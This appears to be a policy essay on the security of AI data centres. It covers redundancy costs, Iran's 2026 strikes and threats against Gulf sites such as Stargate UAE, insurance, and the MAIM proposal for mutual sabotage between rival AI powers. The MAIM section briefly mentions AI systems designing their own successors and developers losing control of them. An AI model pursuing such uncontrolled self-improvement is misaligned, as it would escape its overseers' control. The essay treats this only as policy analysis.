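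Keeping more copies of a model increases the risk that one will be stolen. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that stolen models let hackers build similar ones more cheaply and look for ways to manipulate them. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of five is nearly 5 per cent. An encrypted backup kept offline, with the key stored elsewhere, avoids most of this extra risk. It can't answer users' questions, but it is enough to restart the service.

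Serving users is the next easiest, because a request that would have gone to Texas can go to Ohio, and a chatbot's users would barely notice the delay. This works only if Ohio has free chips. If ten equal sites each run at 95 per cent of capacity and one is destroyed, the other nine can absorb less than half of its work. To absorb all of it, the ten sites would have to run at no more than 90 per cent in normal times. A company without that margin could pause training and use the freed chips to serve users, or switch users to a smaller model.

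Frontier training is much harder to move. The chips exchange results after every step of the calculation, so companies pack them closely together. Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, while Stargate's Abilene site draws about 295 megawatts, according to the June article in Help Net Security. Companies plan larger sites, including an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a campus in Utah with its own 9-gigawatt power station, the Modern War Institute reports.

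Lee writes that in April 2024 about half of the more than 2,500 American data centres were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas, but that builders were placing new AI training sites elsewhere, in states such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming. The new sites spread data centres more evenly across the country, but the computing power used for training remains concentrated because each site is so large.

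Companies can now train one model at several sites. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained its Gemini 2.5 models across multiple data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, with dedicated fibre so that they could work on the same model. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated that year that a company could run a 10-gigawatt training job over about two dozen sites, though nobody has built such a network.

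These systems need very fast connections. A different method lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, so much slower connections are enough. Researchers at Google found in 2025 that their version, DiLoCo, matched or beat ordinary training on models of up to a few billion parameters. In 2026 the company Covenant AI reported training a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet. Both efforts were well short of frontier scale. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models.

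Spreading a training run over more sites may make it easier to stop. If every site has to finish each step before the next can begin, losing any one of them halts the whole job, and a saboteur has more places to attack. The job survives only if the software can drop the missing site and continue with the rest. Salpekar and colleagues designed such software at Meta to cope with ordinary breakdowns. A developer also needs recent checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, at another location. It would then lose equipment and time in a strike, but very little finished training.

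Power equipment can be the slowest part of a campus to replace. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, found in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. An attacker that destroys a campus's transformers could therefore keep undamaged chips idle for more than two years, unless the owner finds replacements elsewhere. But four spares, at an assumed $10 million each, would cost $40 million, about 0.13 per cent of the cost of a $30 billion campus. Buying spares early and storing them off site may be the most cost-effective way to protect a campus, though some transformers are built for one location and won't fit another.

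### Attackers who want to be noticed

Redundancy keeps services running, so it best deters attackers who want to interrupt them. It is much less likely to deter attackers who want pictures of a burning building or a fall in a company's share price.

Suppose that half of the attacker's V of 100 comes from lost services and half from publicity. Perfect redundancy would remove the first half and cut the expected gain to 40, which is less than the cost of 59, so it would deter the attack. If 80 of the 100 came from publicity, the same redundancy would cut V only to 80 and the expected gain to 64. The attack would then go ahead, even though customers would lose no service.

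Iran's strikes were probably meant in large part to punish and to warn. The Modern War Institute article argues that they let Iran punish important American companies and signal that more attacks would follow. Daniel Benaim, a former American official quoted by The Straits Times, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. Those states also lost business when AWS customers recovered by moving their systems abroad, as when a bank moves from Bahrain to Europe. If Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's future as a technology hub, good backups abroad may even have helped Iran do so.

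Active defence, hardening and quick, visible rebuilding are better suited to this kind of attacker. A drone shot down over the desert, for example, has little propaganda value.

A company that quietly keeps spare capacity abroad will recover from an attack but won't have deterred it. To deter attacks, it can announce that it could lose any site and still maintain service, without saying where the backups are. Rivals will doubt such claims, because companies say their services are fine after almost every attack, as VK did in October. Regular public tests, in which an operator switches off a site and outside monitors measure what happens, would be more convincing.

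### The $500 billion estimate

*Securing the Stack* (June 2026), a report by the Washington think tank American Security Project, gives the most prominent estimate of what redundancy would cost the United States. It calls for at least $500 billion of investment in AI computing beyond current projections, and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences, by 2030.

The report doesn't show how it arrived at either number. It cites only a study by the consultancy Bain for the first and a property adviser's guide to the cost of building data centres for the second. Bain's study estimates that meeting expected worldwide demand for AI computing would take about $500 billion of investment a year. If the first number came from that estimate, it reflects how much computing customers are expected to want, not how much the country should hold in reserve.

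At $30 billion per gigawatt, the estimated $500 billion would buy about 17 gigawatts of capacity. The American Security Project says that more than $500 billion has already gone into new AI data centres in the United States, so the extra money could roughly duplicate everything that spending built. That would match the report's description of a fully fault-tolerant data centre, in which every system has a duplicate. But hardly anyone needs full duplication. With 10 per cent spare capacity, as in the ten-site example, $500 billion would back up $5 trillion worth of data centres. The estimate could therefore be several times too high, or too low if the country wants to duplicate everything it builds by 2030.

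The $2 billion looks small. It would buy 100 counter-drone systems at $20 million each and leave nothing for cybersecurity. Split among three dozen of the largest campuses, it comes to about $56 million each, which might cover fences, guards, staff checks and some counter-drone equipment. That could be reasonable for a country at peace, but in a war like the one in the Gulf, the full $2 billion would pay for about two days of interceptions at the rate reported for the UAE.

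Lack of power may be a bigger obstacle to building backup sites than lack of money. The American Security Project reports that about 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May, largely for lack of power, and that only about 1 per cent of data centre space is available. PJM, the grid operator that serves Virginia and Pennsylvania, fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserves it needs for reliability. A backup site on the same overstretched grid may fail along with the site it backs up. Texas is the only large cluster that forecasters expect to have enough electricity through 2030. That makes it attractive for spare capacity, but building there would concentrate more of the industry in one state.

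An operator can keep chips in reserve without leaving them idle by using them for work it is willing to interrupt, such as experiments or batches of low-priority requests, and switching them to essential services after an attack. A government could get a useful reserve this way without waiting for 17 gigawatts of new construction, provided it had agreed with the companies beforehand which work would stop and which customers would come first.

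### Data that may not leave the country

The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. Data-localisation laws can forbid this by requiring certain data to stay inside a country, usually to protect privacy or to keep it from foreign courts and spies. The UAE, for example, has restricted the transfer of health records abroad since 2019. In March, AWS urged its Gulf customers to move and told them to take account of their "data residency requirements", which may have ruled out the safest places for some of them.

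Localisation is most dangerous in small countries. Two copies kept in the United States can be 3,000 kilometres apart, but any two sites in Bahrain are close enough for the same attack to reach both.

On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia invaded, Ukraine's parliament voted to allow government data to be moved to commercial clouds, which the country's laws had largely prevented. According to Microsoft, one of Russia's early cruise missiles hit a government data centre. Amazon shipped suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine through Poland, and by December it held about 10 petabytes of Ukrainian data, including land registers and tax records that could now survive a strike on Kyiv. The move did much less to protect local internet providers and television stations, whose equipment has to be near its users, and Russia disrupted them in 2026.

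Few governments will get a week's notice, so writing the exception into law in peacetime would be safer. Estonia has gone further and, since the late 2010s, has kept copies of its most important state databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, with legal protection similar to that of an embassy building. Governments could also store encrypted copies abroad and keep the keys at home.

Localisation still has a reasonable purpose, because a government that keeps everything abroad depends on a host country and foreign companies that could cut it off. For most countries, the sensible compromise is to run services at home in normal times and keep a copy abroad that can take over.

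### Who would pay

At present, governments pay for most air defence, companies pay for their own walls, generators and sometimes counter-drone systems, and customers pay to keep copies of their data in distant regions. Kantarcioglu notes that storing copies within one region is often cheaper because transferring the data costs less. Customers therefore have a reason to keep their copies in one region, although that form of protection failed in the Gulf.

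Each party also pays only for its own losses. A cloud company will buy backup up to the point where it saves the company money, but it won't count the harm to a hospital that loses its records or the pressure on a government to retaliate. It also won't count the deterrent effect, which benefits its competitors too. The market will therefore probably supply less redundancy than a country needs, even if every company behaves sensibly.

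Regulators could require cloud companies to keep a second copy of essential services' data at least several hundred kilometres away, and let them pass the cost on to customers. This would be fairly cheap for banks and hospitals, because storage costs far less than AI chips. The American Security Project wants federal minimum standards for the security of AI data centres, with stricter rules for larger and more important sites.

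Spare AI chips are expensive, so companies would fiercely resist a government that required them to keep a reserve without paying them for it. If a $3 billion reserve site lasts five years before its chips are out of date, it costs $600 million a year before electricity. A government could pay companies to keep this capacity available, much as some electricity markets pay power stations to stand ready for a shortage. The payment could be much smaller if the company were free to use the chips until an emergency, but then the government would need the power to inspect the site and run unannounced tests. Otherwise, it might discover only during an attack that the company had already promised the capacity to someone else.

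## Facilities abroad and in private hands

Companies own most AI infrastructure, and some of it is outside the country that would have to threaten retaliation for an attack on it. An attacker may doubt that the United States would fight over a company's buildings in Abu Dhabi. A company that expects the United States to defend its facilities may build in places it would otherwise avoid.

### Who would defend an American site in the Gulf

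Amazon and OpenAI have guards and engineers but no air defences, so the host country's forces would have to provide most of the defence against an air attack. The UAE has its own American-made Patriot and THAAD batteries. American troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, could help, as they did in January 2022, when they fired Patriots at missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement had launched at the emirate.

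These interceptors are made in American factories, whoever fires them. In July 2026 President Trump's advisers were worried about depleting the American arsenal, according to Reuters' *Iran says it will halt strikes* (2026). In a long war, the UAE could value an American promise to resupply its interceptors as much as a promise to fight.

No public agreement appears to oblige the United States to do either. The two countries have had a defence cooperation agreement since 1994, and Washington named the UAE a "major defense partner" in 2024, but neither created a mutual defence treaty like NATO's. The UAE doesn't seem to have an equivalent of Trump's order on Qatar. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* adds that his executive order protecting data centres at home does not extend to Abu Dhabi.

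In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on an American-owned tanker was not in itself an attack on the United States, because the tanker did not fly the American flag. By the same reasoning, a missile that hits an American company's data centre in the UAE is an attack on the UAE, which can then ask the United States to help defend it. The UAE may prefer not to ask if it fears that American retaliation would lead to more missile attacks.

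In 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, the United States made its commitment to protect Kuwaiti oil tankers clear by putting American flags on 11 of them, at Kuwait's request, and escorting them through the Gulf. The attacks continued. An Iranian missile hit one of the reflagged tankers that October, and American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. A public agreement that names a data centre, or American troops stationed there, might make a similar commitment clear.

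### Iran's threat against Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the $30 billion first phase of the campus planned for Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco as partners. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American chips. A promise to defend sites "owned by an American company" might not cover a campus led by an Emirati one.

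Iran drew no such distinction. Its list of 18 technology companies that it considered legitimate targets included G42 (w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, 2026). On 3 April, an Iranian general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, issued a threat in a video that showed satellite imagery of the Stargate UAE campus (Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat*, 2026). He said that if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants, Israel's energy and communications infrastructure would face "complete and utter annihilation", as would similar companies in the region with American shareholders (eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*).

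The campus's location had not been public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the video showed the correct site and that it is near Al Dhafra air base. American air defences may give the campus some protection because it is close to the base, but Iran attacked the base during the war.

Iran's target lists did not say what would bring a strike, but Zolfaghari threatened one if Iranian power plants were bombed. G42 and OpenAI had no control over that decision and could only lobby Trump, who did. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Iran's more recent threats against cables and data centres are meant to prompt such lobbying. He told Reuters, in *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, that Tehran wants Gulf governments and company executives to press Trump over the risk to their investments.

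Trump had given Iran until the evening of 7 April to reopen the Strait of Hormuz or lose its power plants and bridges. About an hour before the deadline, he suspended the bombing for two weeks. American and Israeli forces had already hit some infrastructure, including railways and bridges, but the attack on power plants that Iran had warned against did not take place, and neither did Iran's threatened strike on Stargate.

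This is consistent with the threat having worked, but Trump had plenty of other reasons to stop. He cited Pakistan's request for more time, progress towards a peace agreement and the achievement of his military objectives, and he made the pause conditional on Iran reopening the strait (The Straits Times, *Trump agrees to suspend attack on Iran by 2 weeks*). High oil prices had put him under political pressure. Legal experts had also told NPR that destroying infrastructure without distinguishing civilian from military targets would be a war crime (*Trump backs down from imminent threat to annihilate Iran, announcing 2-week ceasefire*, 2026).

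Stargate was also a late addition to a much larger threat. On 23 March Iran had threatened, on the same condition, power plants that supply American bases and any infrastructure "in which Americans have shares". Singh reports in *Iran threatens to target power plants across Gulf, UAE's Barakah nuclear plant* that Iranian news agencies then published a list of possible targets that included the UAE's nuclear power station. Stargate had no working capacity yet, and at $30 billion per gigawatt, the 200 megawatts due to open in 2026 were worth about $6 billion. The threat to Stargate probably wouldn't have changed the mind of a president who was willing to risk the Gulf's electricity and water.

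The evidence that Iran's threats worked is stronger for later in the summer, after the ceasefire had collapsed. In early August Trump called off what he said would have been "the biggest attack since World War II", citing hopes for the talks and requests for restraint from Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. Such requests are the mechanism Vatanka describes. Naharnet's *Iran threatened to 'black out' Gulf if US hit power plants* (2026) reports that Iran had just sent a private warning with a long list of Gulf targets. But the officials who disclosed the warning spoke of power and desalination plants, not data centres. Trump may also have found it convenient to credit his allies, since his advisers had told him in July that they were running out of targets.

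The UAE changed its plans more visibly than the United States did. By September it was preparing to spread most of the campus across the country, though its review had begun soon after Iran's first attacks, weeks before the video. *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*, in the Tehran Times, presents the redesign as a victory for Iran. But the redesign may reduce Iran's leverage, because threatening a dispersed and partly buried network would put less pressure on the UAE than threatening a single campus.

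### Does hosting American computing protect the host?

Some people hope that American data centres abroad protect their host countries, because an attack on the centres would draw in the United States. In his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, the journalist Craig Addison made a similar argument about Taiwan, that its chip factories protected it from China because the world, and the United States above all, could not do without them. Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase "silicon shield" in 2021, when she was Taiwan's president.

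Nobody appears to have made the full argument about Gulf data centres in print before 2026. War on the Rocks published a case for building them, but its main argument was that they would give the United States leverage over countries hedging between Washington and Beijing. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes a broader strategy, in which the Gulf states spent decades investing in the American economy and aligning with Washington to secure its protection. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* suggests that computing could raise the region's importance in American policy, as oil once did.

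The March strikes on AWS are strong evidence against the simplest version of this idea, since the UAE hosted both American computing and American troops and Iran attacked it anyway. They are weaker evidence about peacetime, because the United States was already in the war.

A better peacetime test came in September 2019, when drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil plant at Abqaiq and cut the country's oil production by about half. Washington blamed Iran. Trump said the attack had been on Saudi Arabia, not the United States, and responded with sanctions and extra air defences but no air strikes. Saudi oil mattered far more to the world economy than any Gulf data centre does now. The United States might have responded more harshly if the plant had been American-owned, but a country that relies on this has little evidence for it.

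Hosting foreign companies' data centres can also make an attack more attractive. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran gained more from hitting an American technology company than it would have from hitting another foreign firm, because such companies drive the American stock market. Responsible Statecraft points out that Iran did not strike Chinese data centres in the Gulf. However, Chinese companies have fewer sites there, and Iran had good reason not to anger the main buyer of its oil.

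In the invented example, suppose hosting raises the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 0.3 to 0.5, but also the value of the damage from 100 to 130. The expected gain is then 104 and the expected loss 95, so the attacker still strikes the host, even though hosting has made the threat of retaliation more credible.

Gulf data centres are also easier to replace than Taiwan's factories. Most AWS customers avoided a disaster by resuming work in other regions, but this also showed Washington that it could manage without the sites. Better backups therefore weaken the host's claim to American protection. That claim could become stronger if companies trained frontier models in the Gulf and could not train them elsewhere.

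### What a guarantee would encourage

A public promise to defend AI infrastructure could lead companies to take more risk, because someone else would bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Latitude Media puts industrial electricity in the UAE and Saudi Arabia at 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly half the American price. A 1-gigawatt campus running all year would therefore save about $480 million by locating there.

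Suppose the campus costs $30 billion and has a 2 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war. The expected loss is $600 million a year, more than the $480 million saved by building in the Gulf, so a company that bore the risk itself would build in the United States. If the government covers the loss for free, the company builds in the Gulf and keeps the saving, while taxpayers take on the expected loss.

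One remedy is for the government to protect only sites that are far from military bases and meet a security standard, and whose operators report intrusions and the essential services that depend on the site. RUSI says that most governments don't know in detail which critical services rely on which cloud sites, so the reporting would be useful in itself. If these precautions halved the risk in the example, the expected loss would fall to $300 million. The Gulf would then be the better location as long as the precautions cost less than $180 million a year.

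American flood insurance shows how hard such conditions are to maintain. Since 1968 the federal government has sold cover to property owners in places that adopt rules for building on flood plains. It has often charged less than the risk warranted and has paid to repair some houses repeatedly. In 2017 Congress had to cancel $16 billion of the programme's debt.

Conditions on protecting data centres would also be hard to enforce after an attack. If Iran destroyed an American company's campus, a president could hardly deny the company help because it had failed an inspection. The company would know this in advance, so the US government needs to enforce the conditions before anything is built. It can do so through the export licences that advanced AI chips require. It has already used access to chips to get the UAE to cut its AI ties with China, and it could refuse chips to a badly sited campus.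 If it asks too much, however, other countries may buy from China instead.

Companies may not need a guarantee. On 10 March the consultancy DGA Group predicted in *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026) that American-led investment would remain resilient over the long term. If that is right, taxpayers would be paying for projects that would go ahead anyway. But the forecast predates Iran's threat to Stargate and the UAE's redesign. In *Silicon Valley's Bad Bet on the Gulf*, Bartnick (2026) instead argues that the build-out "was doomed from the start", in which case a guarantee would support a mistake.

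### Insurance and warnings

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover for it. Insurers can raise the price or withdraw at short notice, and a war may damage many insured properties at once. A premium of 0.1 per cent on a $30 billion campus is $30 million a year. At 2 per cent it is $600 million, which would cancel the saving on electricity. Knowing the full premium helps a company choose a site, and subsidised cover would hide it.

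Harding's proposal for CSIS is that the government examine whether insurance leaves a gap after acts of war and, if it does, consider acting as a backup insurer. The government has previously insured airlines this way. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers cancelled airlines' cover for war damage to third parties, and the government sold them replacement cover until 2014. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance, created in 2002, would not help a data centre in the Gulf, because it is largely limited to losses inside the United States.

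Covert sabotage is harder to insure than a missile strike because the parties may disagree about whether it was an act of war. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that the Russian attack was a warlike act. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. A government backstop would need its own rule for deciding who was responsible, and the decision would have to come faster than a court's.

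Insurance also does little to deter. It pays for new chips but doesn't keep a service running, and an attacker who wants to hurt the United States may not care whether a company or the Treasury pays. A large insured loss might even give a government more reason to retaliate, but this would deter an attacker only if the attacker knew about it.

Sharing intelligence is cheaper than insurance and creates less moral hazard. Harding writes that many companies employ people with security clearances, yet complain that what they receive from the government is thin, inconsistent or late. According to Scroll.in, CSIS analysts warned only weeks before the war that data centres in the Gulf could become targets, as refineries had been. A company can do more with a specific warning than with a general one like this. Even a day's notice that drones may be coming would let it copy data abroad, move customers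 and send staff home.

A warning of a threat to Stargate UAE would be of limited use unless it reached G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls. American agencies would have to decide how much to tell a company run by a foreign official. In the United States, early warnings would give the companies that received them an advantage over competitors, so the government would need a defensible rule for deciding which companies to warn.

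### Which work to put abroad

The United States could also limit what it has to defend overseas. Brookings argued in August that the question is which frontier AI assets and workloads belong in which jurisdictions and under what conditions, rather than whether such infrastructure should ever be abroad. The answer would depend on who operates a site, what it runs and how closely the host country's aims match America's. The paper sets out the problem but does not yet offer a framework. Further papers are due over the following nine months, with funding from the philanthropic arm of Google, which has data centres in the Gulf.

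Brookings notes that answering users' requests benefits from being near the users, while training depends much less on location. This suggests a partial answer, since a company could serve Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi and train its frontier models in the United States. Losing the Gulf site would then interrupt a regional service without stopping the development of the next model, and Washington would have less reason to go to war over it. But a site that answers requests still needs a copy of the model's weights. For the most valuable models, a company might have to send a weaker version abroad or answer requests more slowly from home.

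Brookings also warns that a host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data, and that if much of America's training capacity stood in one country, that country could use it as leverage in a dispute. The United States might also have to make new commitments to defend that country, as some people argue it must defend Taiwan because of its chip factories. In Brookings's view, no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety.

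The United States may not be able to build all of its AI infrastructure at home. American projects can wait years for power and permits, and some counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centres. If these delays push frontier training overseas to places such as the Gulf, county decisions could add to what American forces have to defend there.

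## Sabotage between rival AI powers

Deterring every attack on AI infrastructure would be a mistake if some AI projects are so dangerous that rivals should be able to stop them. MAIM, a proposal for mutual threats of sabotage, is based on that possibility. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If they are right, a government that buries its data centres and threatens to bomb anyone who attacks them could make war more likely.

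### The argument for staying vulnerable

MAIM is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. Its proposers reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. They also argue that large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They conclude that states will threaten to disrupt any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that no state will risk such a bid because every state expects this response.

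Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate this argument and answer its critics. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming. The developer might also lose control of the systems, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

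According to an essay that MIRI published as its author's own opinion, the threatened attacks escalate in steps from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to back down and suits a saboteur that doesn't know how much force it needs.

Because MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to disrupt, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They also want governments to discuss red lines, explain which acts would bring which response, and let each other verify what their data centres are doing. A comment under a critical essay, evidently by one of MAIM's proposers, goes further, suggesting that rivals might agree to keep their computing power concentrated even when they no longer need to. The UAE decided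 almost the reverse after Iran's strikes.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists more steps for supporters of MAIM. One is to build AI sites well away from towns and military bases, so that sabotage kills fewer people. Another is to keep security below the level needed to keep out the most capable foreign spies.

### Whether a lead in AI would frighten a rival

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons why the leading country might never get far enough ahead to dominate. Progress may stay gradual, the country behind may steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces may survive whatever a superintelligence can do to them. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supports some of this scepticism. He argues that a country that built artificial general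 intelligence (AGI), which matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail.

The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts that the gap between countries is what matters, but argues that if AI research speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. Nobody has observed recursive self-improvement from start to finish, so neither side can prove its case. MAIM requires a rival's leaders to believe in this danger strongly enough to risk a war, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

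Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their computer systems, whatever political leaders think about superintelligence. China's intrusions into American infrastructure support the point about preparation, but those leaders would probably decide whether to attack, so their views still matter. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley. A government that doubts AGI will be decisive has little reason to bomb a rival over it.

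### Red lines that are hard to see

Recursive self-improvement by AI makes a poor red line because it comes so late, according to a MIRI essay. AI that writes ordinary software may be only slightly less advanced than AI that finds a way to disable a nuclear arsenal. AI research is also being automated gradually, so a country can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Moving the line back to models that could carry out a recursion causes other problems. Models that are better at general programming are usually better at AI research too, so the line would catch a lot of harmless work. Developers can't accurately predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

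Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, long enough for a rival to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

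Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague line can deter, but the power grid is an easier case because an attacker knows whether it is trying to black out a country. An AI company might cross a vague line without realising it, or a rival might wrongly think it had. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to reduce these misunderstandings, which is plausible if both governments know what their own companies are doing.

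The MIRI essay also points out that the proposal is circular. MAIM's proposers expect the threat of sabotage to win a state the right to inspect its rival's projects, but until it has inspections, the state may be unable to tell whether the rival has crossed a line that would trigger sabotage. It could threaten ordinary data centres or other assets instead, but that would look like blackmail. Spying could partly solve the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, so a government might see enough at first, as long as the companies don't improve their security.

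MIRI's essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Chip factories and huge data centres are far easier to monitor than research methods, but limits on them would also delay useful AI.

### Delay or defeat

Hendrycks and Khoja have good reasons for thinking that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. In 2026, drones shut down several large data centres within days, which partly supports their view. But China can't fly cheap drones to Texas from its own territory, so it would need long-range missiles, saboteurs inside the United States or malicious software.

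Disrupting a project is also easier than ending it. A developer that discovers sabotage can restore an earlier saved copy of its model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed down but kept going. These exercises are a small sample and reflect what the players and organisers believed.

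A delay could still be enough if the leader isn't far ahead. If an American project has a six-month lead, a six-month delay lets China catch up. But then the United States has the same reason to sabotage China's project, and both governments have to keep attacking.

Sabotage can slow an AI project without deterring a government from starting it. Suppose that a state values winning the race at 1,000 and the attempt costs 50. If sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project, trying is still worth (0.4 × 1,000) − 50 = 350. The chance would have to exceed 95 per cent before staying out became the better choice. At 60 per cent, the rival would also need deterrence by punishment, threatening a further penalty worth at least 350. That would presumably mean attacking something other than AI, with a greater danger of escalation.

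Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage gives up the programme anyway, so it has little to lose by continuing and risking an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it hardened its projects, refused to negotiate and ignored mild sabotage, others would also know that its intentions were hostile. The events of 2026 make this last inference less reliable. A country may now move its data centres underground because it fears Iranian drones, and a rival could not tell its motive from satellite images.

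### How the threats could lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of sabotage may itself be deterrable. The United States threatened in 2018 to respond to major attacks on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile attack would be even more dangerous, because most Chinese missiles that can reach Virginia are designed to carry nuclear warheads, and the United States might respond before it knew whether an incoming missile carried one.

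Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but they think the race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. In their view, agreed steps and inspections would make those attacks less likely. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

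This last claim conflicts with their hope that early, mild attacks will warn a rival that it has gone too far. Covert sabotage may slow a project, but it is a bad way to communicate, because a rival that recognises the sabotage but can't identify the saboteur doesn't know whom to negotiate with.

Delaney puts the chance that the whole argument for MAIM holds at about 25 per cent, the product of three estimates. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would set American AI back by half a year or more, and another 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's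 judgement, but they show that MAIM depends on several uncertain conditions all being met.

### When a state attacks first

A preventive attack is one that a state launches because it expects to be in a worse position later. Fearon argued in 1995 that such attacks stem from a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The temptation to attack grows if the expected shift in power is large, if an attack seems likely to prevent it, and if war seems less damaging than the shift.

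In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive attack and applied it to AGI, using three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

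A plausible reason is that a country that is behind would have to accept the certain harm of a war to avoid a loss that might never come. A country that already has AGI knows better what it would lose if its rival caught up, and may expect its new capabilities to make a war easier to win. This is a problem for MAIM, which focuses mainly on the risk that the country that is behind will attack the leader. But Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is about war, so it doesn't rule out frequent covert sabotage.

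The United States faced a similar choice in September 1964, when President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China tested its first bomb a month later, and the two countries have avoided a nuclear war since. Israel, by contrast, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a more determined, secret weapons programme. Bombing an AI project could similarly persuade a government to hide the next one and give it more money.

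### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

Stokes's report, published on 27 August 2026, considers what the United States might do if China were about to build AGI first. Its recommendations include running an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China succeeds.

The passages TechRadar quotes from Stokes's report describe a range of options, although its article, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes the report sound like a call to attack. Stokes thinks sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and he puts missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous choice. CNAS says he assumes AGI for the sake of analysis and makes no judgement about whether it will arrive, but TechRadar writes that his report suggests AGI is inevitable.

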